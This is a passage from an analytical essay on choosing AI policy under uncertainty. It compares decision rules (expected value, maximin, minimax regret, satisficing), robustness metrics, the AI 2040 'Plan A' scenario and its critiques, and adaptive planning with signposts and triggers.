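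If medium progress has a probability of 0.3 and fast progress has a probability of f, slow progress has a probability of 0.7 − f. The expected scores are then 26 + 70f for A, 81.5 − 85f for B, 60 − 5f for C and 56 for D. B has the highest expected score if f is below about 0.27, C if f is between about 0.27 and about 0.45, and A if f is higher.

No set of probabilities gives D the highest expected score, even if the probability of medium progress isn't 0.3. C has a higher expected score than D unless fast progress is more than 80 percent likely, and in that case A's is much higher than both.

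**Maximin** means choosing the policy with the best worst case:

choose x to maximise [the minimum over s of u(x, s)]

The worst scores are 20 for A, 10 for B, 55 for C and 56 for D, so the planner picks D. D scores one point higher than C if progress is fast, and four points lower in each of the other futures.

**Minimax regret** starts from the gap between a policy's score and the best score any available policy gets in the same future. The planner finds each policy's largest gap and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

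regret(x, s) = [the maximum over all policies y of u(y, s)] − u(x, s)

choose x to minimise [the maximum over s of regret(x, s)]

The best available scores are 90, 60 and 95, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Fast | Medium | Slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| D | 34 | 4 | 39 | 39 |

The planner now picks C.

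**Satisficing** means looking for a policy that is good enough in as many futures as possible. The planner sets a threshold t and counts:

pass rate(x) = number of futures in which u(x, s) is at least t ÷ total number of futures

With a threshold of 50, C and D both pass in all three futures. At exactly 56, only D does. At 60, C passes in two futures, A and B in one each, and D in none. Above 60, C never passes, and A and B tie for first until the threshold exceeds 90. So someone who favors a particular policy can often find a threshold that makes it win. The planner should be able to explain what goes wrong in a future where a policy scores just below the threshold.

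The rules also need different information. Only expected value needs probabilities. Satisficing needs only a pass or fail in each future, and maximin needs only a ranking of the results. Expected value and regret depend on the size of the differences between scores, which is harder to agree on. For example, if the government decided that no result was worth more than 70 points, the maximum regret would be 15 for C and 14 for D, so D would be the better choice under the regret rule.

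### A rejected policy can change the winner

Suppose the finance ministry now declares B unaffordable. Nobody was going to choose B under minimax regret, since it had the largest maximum regret of all, so removing it should make no difference. But B set the standard for slow progress. Without it, the best available score there falls from 95 to 60, and the regrets become:

| Policy | Fast | Medium | Slow | Maximum regret |
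|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| D | 34 | 4 | 4 | 34 |

The planner now picks D instead of C, by 34 points to 35, even though neither policy's score has changed in any future. Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other three rules don't have this problem, because they score each policy on its own.

The defect makes minimax regret easy to manipulate. An official who prefers C to D only has to put B on the list, knowing that it will lose. A consultant can also change the result by accident, by adding an extreme option for completeness.

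Defenders of regret can reply that B was relevant. If B was available, a government that chose D and then saw slow progress would have given up 39 points. If B was not available, it would have given up only four. This fairly describes how a minister would feel, or how the opposition would attack the minister, but it's a poor reason to change the ranking of C and D, since the country fares the same under each of them whether or not B was available.

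A planner can reduce the problem by measuring every policy against a fixed benchmark, such as current law or the best result any policy could achieve in each future. Rennels and colleagues used the best achievable result in each of their 100 climate-economy models, so dropping a losing candidate from the list would not change their benchmarks. Nobody can calculate the optimal AI policy for a given future, so an AI policy planner will usually have to use current law as the benchmark or settle the list of serious candidates before scoring them.

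### How often the measures disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks every measure down into three choices: what to record in each future (the score, the regret, or a pass or fail), which futures to count, and how to combine the results. Maximin and minimax regret both use only a policy's worst result, measured as a score in maximin and as regret in minimax regret. An equally weighted average and a pass rate both use every future, but the pass rate doesn't show how far a policy is above or below the threshold.

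McPhail and colleagues compared the rankings from ten measures in three case studies. In the first, they evaluated 72 plans for expanding southern Adelaide's water supply, using options such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, under 125 scenarios. The others concerned the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both put two plans in the same order or rated them equal.

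| Measures compared | Adelaide | Lake Como: flooding | Lake Como: irrigation | Dutch river: damage | Dutch river: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equally weighted average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and equally weighted average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Adelaide is the exception because many of its plans failed to meet demand in any year of their worst scenario. Maximin therefore rates those plans as equally bad, while the other measures still distinguish between them. Similarly, if a set of AI scenarios included one so bad that every policy ended in humans losing control, a planner using maximin would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

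Two measures can agree on most pairs of policies and still rank different policies first, which matters because a government adopts only the top one. In the four-policy table, maximin ranks the policies D, C, A, B and minimax regret ranks them C, D, A, B. They agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent, but disagree on whether C or D is best. The comparison of rankings also leaves out satisficing, so it doesn't show how often a pass rate would agree with the other measures.

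*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing, using water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. It found more disagreement over which plan to choose. Choices of method, including the definition of robustness, led to substantially different plans, although McPhail and colleagues note that the two regret measures tended to agree. Herman and colleagues recommend searching for good plans instead of starting with a fixed list, and judging them by several minimum requirements at once. They say the people affected should help to set those requirements.

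That recommendation suits a water utility, whose managers know what it means to run short and have seen it happen. Thresholds for AI policy are harder to set. One official might count a future as acceptable if nobody loses control of an AI system, while another might also require that no single company or government ends up with most of the power. Different policies would meet each standard, so officials arguing about robustness would really be arguing about what the government wants, though it is still useful to do that openly.

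A planner who can't settle on one measure can report several. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures on a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and recommended using more than one. They found it especially useful to show a policy's average result separately from the spread around it. In the example, C averages 58 and ranges from 55 to 60, while B averages 52 and ranges from 10 to 95. A single robustness score would hide B's risks, but an official who sees both the average and the range can decide whether to accept them.

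If one policy scores higher than another in every future, it does at least as well by all four rules, so the planner can discard the weaker one without choosing a measure. The planner can't discard any of the four policies here this way, because each beats every other in at least one future.

### Does averaging already deal with uncertainty?

Many decision theorists would say that the planner should use expected value. On this Bayesian view, probabilities express how sure a person is, so they already cover uncertainty about AI progress. Being unsure about the probabilities themselves changes little. If one adviser puts fast progress at 0.2 and another at 0.5, and the planner trusts them equally, the planner's own probability is 0.35. The expected scores are then 58.25 for C, 56 for D, 51.75 for B and 50.5 for A. C scores highest because it does reasonably well whichever adviser is right,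 and the planner can find this without a special measure of robustness.

Bayesians can add that the other rules ignore information. A planner who follows maximin picks D whether the chance of fast progress is 1 percent or 79 percent. If it is 1 percent, and medium progress still has a 30 percent chance, B has an expected score of about 81. Choosing D over B then gives up 25 points of expected score to do one point better than C in the very unlikely case that progress is fast.

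There is also a well-known argument from consistency. Leonard Savage, the statistician whom McPhail and colleagues credit with minimax regret, later proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected value, for some set of probabilities and some way of valuing outcomes. Someone who prefers C to D when B is an option, but D to C when B is removed, does not meet those conditions.

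Averaging can justify a great deal of caution if the model includes the disasters people worry about. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes a climate study that maximised expected welfare in a model with five possible tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, each of which could make others more likely. Including the tipping points raised the initial estimate of the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

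People who favour robustness reply that the planner has no good reason to trust the two advisers equally. B wins if the planner gives the first adviser more than about 77 percent of the weight, and A wins if that weight is below about 16 percent. So the averaging rule gives a definite answer only because the planner has supplied a number that may have no good evidence behind it. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Rennels and colleagues point out that it assumes there is no reason to think one model more likely than another, which is not always true of climate models. It is even less likely to be true of a handful of AI scenarios that someone chose because they were interesting.

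The advantage of using one distribution can also be illusory if the distribution is wrong. The *AI 2027* team's model, for example, assigned a very low probability to the speed-up the team later inferred from METR's findings. This is a reason to use a wider distribution, as a Bayesian would answer, but it doesn't determine how much wider it should be.

Both sides sometimes appeal to how people behave. Rennels and colleagues mention several studies in which people avoided options with unknown probabilities, and a continuing debate over whether that behavior should guide policy. It shouldn't by itself, because people also judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, and nobody proposes building that into a decision rule.

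Most of the practical disagreement disappears if the planner uses a range of probabilities instead of one set or none. Suppose officials accept that fast progress has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, with medium progress fixed at 0.3. This table shows how far each policy's expected score falls behind the best available one at the two ends of that range, where every policy's shortfall is at its largest except A's and B's zero or near-zero ends:

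| Policy | Fast progress at 0.2 | Fast progress at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 22 |
| C | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 8.5 | 5 |

The larger figure in each row is the furthest that policy can fall behind anywhere in the range. C is never more than 5.5 points behind, whereas A and B can each be more than 20 behind. Officials who disagree about the probability can therefore agree on C, and they know roughly how many points they might give up by compromising. The range is still a judgement. If the evidence narrowed it to between 0.1 and 0.2, B would be best throughout and there would be no reason to choose C.

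### Adding scenarios of one kind

A planner who gives every scenario equal weight can change the result by writing more scenarios. With one scenario for each speed of progress, the average scores are 50 for A, 52 for B, 58 for C and 56 for D, so C wins. If the planner adds two more slow scenarios, with different plots but the same scores as the original slow one, three of the five scenarios are now slow, and B wins with an average of 69. If the planner adds two more fast scenarios instead, A wins with an average of 66.

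Pass rates also change when scenarios are added. With a threshold of 60, C passes in two of the original three scenarios and comes first. After the office adds the two fast scenarios, C passes in two out of five and A in three out of five, so A comes first. Similarly, the share of computer runs in which a policy fails changes if the analyst samples one part of the range more heavily than another.

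Maximin and minimax regret depend only on the extremes, so duplicating a scenario doesn't change their results, but adding a single new one can change them greatly. If someone adds a future in which D scores 15 and C scores 50, the maximin choice switches from D to C, however improbable that future is.

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues measured how much the choice of scenarios matters, using a standard test problem about a town that pollutes a lake. They scored 4,611 policies with 300 sets of scenarios. Some sets covered the range of possibilities evenly, some clustered around four different futures, and some ran from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the type of set often changed a policy's robustness value by more than 10 percent but usually had little effect on the ranking of the policies.

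This is encouraging for planners who only need to know which policy is best, but less so for anyone who reports that a policy "succeeds in 80 percent of futures". The researchers caution that the results are probably specific to their case. All the sets also drew on the same ranges for the same five uncertain inputs, so the test couldn't show what happens when a set leaves out a whole kind of future. An earlier airport-planning experiment that they describe came closer to testing this. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range.

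The remedy is to give weights to groups of futures and then divide each group's weight among its scenarios. If slow progress has a weight of one third, three slow scenarios get one ninth each, and C returns to first place with an average of 58. The planner can then add as many slow scenarios as are useful for finding faults in a policy without making slow progress count for more. (How much preparation can achieve in each future is a separate reason to give some futures more attention.)

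### Harm that nobody can undo

Averaging is easiest to defend when a government makes many similar decisions, because good and bad luck then tend to cancel out. No later good luck could make up for humans permanently losing control of AI. McPhail and colleagues advise planners to give more weight to bad scenarios when failure would be more severe, contrasting a city running out of water with a disappointing stream restoration project. They recommend satisficing when a plan must stay within a hard limit.

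A Bayesian can handle irreversible harm by giving it a much lower score. Suppose B's score of 10 under fast progress stands for a permanent loss of control, and the planner changes it to −1,000. If medium progress has a probability of 0.3, B now beats C only when the probability of fast progress is less than about 2 percent, compared with 27 percent before. At −10,000, the limit is about 0.2 percent. A planner who maximizes expected value is now very cautious, but the decision depends on how many points a catastrophe is worth and on whether a small probability is 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and few officials could judge either with confidence.

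Maximin works badly if every policy could end in disaster. Suppose one policy leaves a 20 percent chance of losing control of AI and another leaves a 1 percent chance. Their worst cases are the same, so a planner using maximin would be indifferent between them. Minimax regret at least disregards futures in which every policy fails equally, but its ranking of policies depends on which candidates are listed, which is a serious weakness when the stakes are this high.

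A better approach is to set a limit on the probability of irreversible harm, then use expected value to choose among the policies that meet it. The planner should calculate that probability from the pessimistic end of the range that informed people accept. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and any score below 30 means irreversible harm. A causes such harm if progress is slow, perhaps because the government never gives up its emergency powers, and B causes it if progress is fast. If the probability of fast progress is between 0.2 and 0.5 and that of medium progress is 0.3, each policy could carry up to a 50 percent chance of irreversible harm, so the planner rejects both. C has a higher expected score than D throughout that range, so the planner picks C.

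The limit shouldn't be zero, because no policy, including doing nothing, can guarantee safety. If no policy meets the limit, the planner should take the one with the lowest chance of irreversible harm and keep looking for a better one. The limit also has to cover irreversible harm from the policy itself, as it does with A's emergency powers. A planner who counts only the dangers of AI could approve almost any restriction.

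The line between serious and irreversible harm matters as much as the limit. If C's score of 55 under fast progress also represented irreversible harm, and D's 56 did not, C would fail the test too. D would then be the right choice, and its one-point advantage over C would matter far more than the four points it gives up in each of the other futures.

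## Deciding when to plan for one future anyway

A government that has to pass one law for the whole country has good reason to prefer a compromise like policy C. But an organisation deciding what to work on next year may do better to plan for a single future, even an unlikely one, because the same work can achieve much more in some futures than in others.

Suppose a think tank can spend the year preparing for either fast AI progress, which it considers 25 percent likely, or slow progress, which it considers 75 percent likely. Preparing for fast progress would raise the country's score by 40 points if progress is fast and add nothing if it is slow. Preparing for slow progress would add 8 points if progress is slow and nothing if it is fast. The first option is worth 0.25 × 40 = 10 points on average and the second 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the think tank should prepare for fast progress even though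 it considers slow progress more likely. With these gains, preparing for fast progress is the better option whenever its probability, p, is above 1/6, because 40p is then greater than 8(1 − p).

### Short timelines

Some people who work on AI risk use this argument to prioritise short timelines, meaning futures in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. They think their work would change the outcome more in those futures. Few people have prepared for them, so one well-drafted bill could matter a great deal, whereas if AI takes twenty years, thousands of others will have time to help. If the early date passes without incident, the think tank can still prepare for the later one, but it can't go back and prepare for the early date once that has passed.

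Kokotajlo makes a version of this argument in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies before it seeks a deal with China, partly because a breakthrough could come while the two governments are negotiating.

One reply is that returns diminish. Suppose the gain in either future rises with the square root of the effort, so that the first quarter of the year's effort produces half of the possible gain. The think tank then does best by putting about 74 percent of its effort into planning for fast progress and the rest into planning for slow progress. That split is worth 11.7 points, compared with 10 for planning only for fast progress. The leverage argument is still a reason to put most of the effort into fast progress, but it no longer justifies ignoring slow progress, the likelier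 future.

Some long-run work can wait, but training specialists, building a competent regulator and earning the trust of foreign officials all take years and can't be done in the last eighteen months. If everyone who worries about AI spends each year on emergencies, this slower work will never start. People may also have less influence if timelines are short, since a think tank can do little about a system that arrives before parliament next sits.

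The gain is usually the least certain number in the calculation. In the example, the think tank has to guess it, and the ranking reverses if the gain is below 24 points instead of 40. A planner who compares several futures and picks the one with the highest estimated leverage will also tend to pick one where the estimate is too high. A vivid scenario can make this worse. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on one committee vote in October, so a reader can see exactly where a good policy would help, but real history may offer no such moment.

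### Dividing futures between organisations

No single organisation has to be ready for every future if different organisations prepare for different ones. In the four-policy example, emergency controls scored 90 under fast progress and 20 under slow progress, while new institutions scored 10 under fast progress and 95 under slow. A government that adopts either policy now is taking a big risk. If one think tank drafts the emergency controls and another designs the institutions, the government can wait and adopt whichever plan it needs. It could then score close to 90 under fast progress or 95 under slow, provided that it recognises the situation in time and that starting late doesn't make the policy much less effective.

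A plan can be valuable before anyone wants it. In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI Futures Project wants its scenarios to have different default dates for superintelligence because it is uncertain about timelines. *AI 2040* uses 2030, which is the median estimate of its lead author, Thomas Larsen, but later than Kokotajlo expects.

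Dividing the work like this fails if everyone plans for the same future. Organisations that share funders and read the same things could all have switched to planning for 2027 after the November forecasts, leaving nobody preparing for 2035. A funder or government office therefore needs to keep a list of futures and check that somebody is preparing for each. Specialists also have a motive to exaggerate the probability of the future they plan for, so theirs shouldn't be the only estimate.

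A country also can't split a decision that binds everyone between two plans. It can keep two draft treaties ready, but it can't open all its data centres to Chinese inspectors while secretly racing China.

### Larsen's case for concrete plans

Another argument for planning around one future is that it can produce a better plan. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) complains that most rival proposals for handling very rapid AI progress stay abstract so that they can fit many futures. As a result, nobody has worked out the trade-offs in any one future, and a plan that nobody has played through is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

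The Canadian workshop's conflicting advice on AI adoption supports him. A vague plan can look robust because it doesn't yet specify anything that could fail.

But this is a reason to work out each future in detail, not just one. Larsen himself wants many competing scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others setting out what should. He would like someone to write about an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, a version of his own plan that starts with domestic regulation, an arms-control treaty for AI chips, and a single international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He also wants scenarios about worse plans that governments might find easier to adopt. If others wrote them, each author could concentrate on one future while policymakers compared many.

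### AI 2040 as a test case

*AI 2040* is the most detailed plan of this kind so far. The AI Futures Project presents the adoption of the plan as a recommendation and everything that follows from it as a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and raise the permitted level of AI capability slowly. The group contrasts this "Plan A" with four others:

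| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race as fast as they can |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up part of its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, for example by sabotage |
| A | Agrees with China on a slow, public and closely inspected build-up |
| S | Agrees with China to halt frontier AI development |

The comparison is useful but uneven. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance with a deal. Plan A's scenario therefore has a more cooperative American government as well as a better policy, and readers can't tell how much each contributes. The main chart also leaves out the option of the United States slowing down alone and hoping China follows. Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the story before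 the deal with China, and thinks putting domestic regulation first would also have been more plausible.

Plan A also rests on demanding assumptions. Alexander explains that the American government is wise in the scenario because the authors decided it would be, while other countries pursue their own interests. It assumes that inspectors can locate about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Larsen adds that the governments involved must eventually be able to agree on whether they can prevent the theft of AI models.

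The plan's dates are another assumption, and its authors don't all share it. At the time of his 80,000 Hours interview in July 2026, Kokotajlo saw an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By that estimate, the 2029 deal was as likely as not to come after the event it was meant to control, and the November forecasts made that problem worse. A government that likes Plan A should follow its steps without relying on its dates. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the group's advice, also predicts that the plan will change in practice.

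### Does it matter that the plan is unlikely?

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors gave it 3 to 15 percent. The first range may be higher because "something like it" covers more kinds of deal.

Low odds are a serious fault in a forecast but matter less in a recommendation, because the people reading it can change them. The value of a campaign depends on how far it would raise the odds of adoption and how much adoption would help. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A. If the risk is 55 percent otherwise, a campaign that raises the chance of adoption from 10 to 15 percent lowers the overall risk by 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points. If the same campaign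 could instead raise the chance of a modest law from 30 to 60 percent, and that law cut the risk by 5 points, it would lower the overall risk by only 1.5 points. Campaigning for Plan A is the better choice in this example, but it would be the worse one if the campaign raised the plan's odds by only 3 points.

Friedman objects that a scenario can't "stress-test" a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. He is right that *AI 2040* doesn't test whether a president would propose the deal. It can still test what would happen if one did, as an engineer can check whether a bridge would stand before anyone has agreed to pay for it. Readers go wrong only if they take a convincing account of what would follow the proposal as showing that a president would make it.

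In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz tells people who say Plan A will never happen to start working on an alternative. This reply is fair to critics who have no plan, but not to those who favour a smaller one.

Kokotajlo argues that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible once AI has changed things. After *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. Both encouraged Kokotajlo. They are some evidence that the political odds can change, but signing a petition is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

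The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises. In roughly ten, players began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those games went better on average, though a few still ended badly. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research public, learned little about alignment, and lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the limits. In another, the AI systems were safe but the American president became a dictator. Ten games are too few to estimate a success rate, and these games skipped the hardest step, which is getting both countries interested in a deal.

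### If the agreement breaks down

A planner who concentrates on one future should also ask what the plan does in the others. The most important one here is a future where governments adopt the deal and then abandon it. Friedman reports that the authors' own analysis gives about a 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. As precedents, Alexander cites the START and New START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

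Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains why the deal's collapse could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Plan A holds back software progress, but companies keep building data centres, so the world has about 100 times its starting computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Davidson uses Forethought's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

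That estimate is uncertain. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the factor was about three. Larsen says a tenfold cut in computing power would make the explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If increases work the same way as cuts, a hundredfold increase in computing power would make the explosion 9 to 36 times faster, depending on which of the three central estimates is used.

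The proposed fail-safe is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada, within American reach. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending permission. If the deal breaks down, both sides lose their new computing power, and the race resumes from roughly where it stood before the deal.

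Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Suppose China catches the United States cheating. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it can keep its own and join the race. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation discourages an attack, but here it discourages enforcement. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild.

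This is the hardest objection to answer. By the authors' own figures, 48 percent of such deals fail or are badly impaired and only 15 percent end in catastrophe, so at most 31 percent of the failures can be catastrophic (0.15 ÷ 0.48). Yet Kokotajlo thinks that an uncontrolled race today would more likely than not end in loss of control. The two figures may rest on different definitions of failure, but they are consistent only if a broken deal usually leaves the world safer than no deal, which is hard to believe without the fail-safe.

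Disputes that fall short of cheating pose a related problem. A LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan describes inspection and destruction in detail but gives governments no procedure for making joint decisions. An AI Futures Project author replied that the group had debated this, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loosely structured deal would be a significant improvement. A finished treaty would need more structure, because a government whose only formal remedy is to destroy data centres will probably let most violations go unpunished.

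Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more construction if they needed it, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that systems that gain ability from more computing power may be easier to keep safe, because people can read their reasoning. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, which is a reason to start with the one that governments can reverse.

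### If AI turns out to be less dangerous

How much the risk of collapse matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 percent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, building up computing power could make things much worse. Plan A therefore makes more sense for someone who believes the story in *AI 2027* than for someone who doesn't.

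Alexander says that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and none of this matters. One Astral Codex Ten reader disagreed, because slowing AI would then delay those innovations for no reason. Another wanted more thought about a world in which AI self-improvement stalls. The readers have the better argument, because a plan that reorganises the chip industry and opens research to foreign governments has drawbacks even if the danger never comes, and a planner has to weigh them.

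In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm without first agreeing on a forecast. Their measures include early warning systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks, AI incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

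In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting at AI companies, and agreed that governments should build the capacity to follow the industry and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Because the two sides expect very different futures, their agreement is better evidence that these measures are robust than agreement between groups that share a forecast would be. It is still a shared opinion, since nobody tested the measures scenario by scenario.

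A hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but humanity could not recover from a permanent loss of control, so resilience measures would be useless in that future unless they prevented the disaster. A government can build resilience and prepare for a deal at the same time. Kokotajlo's list of immediate steps includes whistleblower protections and more government expertise in AI, as well as chip tracking and work on verification devices. A government could do all of this now while keeping Plan A as a draft. The two approaches conflict only when it has to decide whether to limit AI development on a large scale.

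### A good bet or an anchor

Planning for one future is reasonable if the planner has estimated the probability and the gain separately, and that future still comes first when the gain is halved. The think tank's favoured future doesn't, because 0.25 × 20 is only 5, so the think tank should keep some staff on slow progress. Somebody else should also be covering the neglected futures, and the plan should either do tolerable harm in them or be easy to reverse. A draft bill is easy to reverse, but a treaty that rebuilds the world's data centres in other countries is not, so the treaty needs much stronger evidence.

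By contrast, a planner who has anchored on a scenario copies dates from the story, or keeps the same plan while the reasons for it change. When a critic lowers the estimated probability of the scenario, the planner raises the estimated leverage to compensate. The planner answers objections with events from the story ("but by then China has agreed") instead of evidence about the world, and can't name a finding that would justify switching to another plan.

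*AI 2040* does fairly well by these standards. It gives low odds for its own proposal and asks for rivals to it, and its authors changed their minds about where to start. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep a deal stable for decades, and would want something faster if even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China. The plan is weakest if AI progress stalls, because its drawbacks would remain but its main benefit would disappear. A government that adopted Plan A without deciding what to do in that case would be relying on the paper's forecast as well as its advice.

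## Planning to change course: signposts, triggers and lead times

In a treaty like Plan A, the two governments could plan for a stall in AI progress, for example by agreeing to lift their limits on AI development if the best systems hardly improve for three years. Any government that can't tell which future it is in can similarly choose a policy for now, decide what to monitor, and settle in advance how it will respond if what it monitors changes.

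The four-policy example shows what a government could gain this way. The compromise policy, C, scored 55 under fast progress and 60 under medium or slow. Suppose the government starts with C, then switches to emergency controls (A) if progress proves fast or to new institutions (B) if it proves slow, and each late switch lowers the score by 15 points. This plan scores 75 under fast progress, 60 under medium and 80 under slow. It does at least as well as C in every future, and its worst score, 60, is higher than any fixed policy's worst score.

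A government can also switch by mistake. If it brings in emergency controls when progress is really medium, it scores 25 instead of 60, a loss of 35 points, whereas a correct switch gains only 20. Leaving slow progress aside, it should switch only if the chance of fast progress is above 35/55, or 64 percent. If switching itself carried no penalty, the threshold would be 36 percent, so reducing that penalty lets a government act on weaker evidence.

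Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that policymakers usually adapt their plans when something unexpected happens, but they improvise the changes. Planning the changes beforehand gives them time to prepare the alternatives.

### Watching the assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners start from an existing plan and look for what could break it. Applied to the licensing law from the earlier examples, the five steps might go like this:

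1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan. The law assumes that training a dangerous system takes a huge amount of computing power.
2. Find the assumptions that could fail within the planning period. Better algorithms could let a company train a dangerous system with too little computing power to need a licence.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening. One would be an unlicensed model that matches a licensed one in safety tests.
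4. Define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds. Officials could ask companies to keep their most efficient training methods secret.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Officials could draft a second version of the law that covers any system with dangerous abilities, however little computing power it took to train.

People easily confuse the last two steps. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference with someone who is planning a dinner date and has an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

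A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Army planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but couldn't find a single event that would clearly show this had happened. Even if the UN intervened in three of the next four conflicts, people could argue about what that meant.

Shell had more luck when it considered building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform depended on high gas prices, which could collapse if European countries dropped an informal 35 percent limit on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners identified politicians who might open up the Soviet Union, including Mikhail Gorbachev, so they knew whose rise to watch for. A change of leader is public and hard to misread, though it doesn't prove that prices will fall.

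Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Their evidence is mainly that planners found their method useful. That is weak support for the method, but a fair reason to try one that takes so little effort.

### Mapping the alternatives

Haasnoot and colleagues propose a method that adds a map of what to do next. For each measure, planners identify an adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which the measure would stop meeting the plan's objectives. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive, and draw the measures as lines on a chart that resembles a metro map. Each line ends where its measure reaches its tipping point, and transfer stations show the other measures still available.

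In their illustration, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then choose among four actions. Actions A and D work for the full 100 years in every scenario. B fails within about another five years, so planners who choose it will soon have to pay for a second change. C works for the full 100 years in all but one scenario. Planners might still choose C if it is much cheaper, as long as they can later switch to A, B or D.

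A map for the licensing law would show it failing once companies can train dangerous systems without needing a licence. The government could then lower the computing threshold, license systems according to their abilities, or seek an international pause. Lowering the threshold stops being an option when training a dangerous system takes so little computing power that thousands of firms have enough. All three options lose much of their value once someone has published a dangerous model for anyone to download.

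A government has to set the trigger before the tipping point, early enough for the next measure to be working by the time the current one fails.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that keeps storm tides out of London. Its designers planned for a useful life of 60 years, based on the climate assumptions of the early 1970s, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024). A major change to London's flood defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, so the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has to plan before it knows how far the sea will rise. In 2012 it published a plan with several possible sequences of upgrades up to 2100 and a procedure for switching between them.

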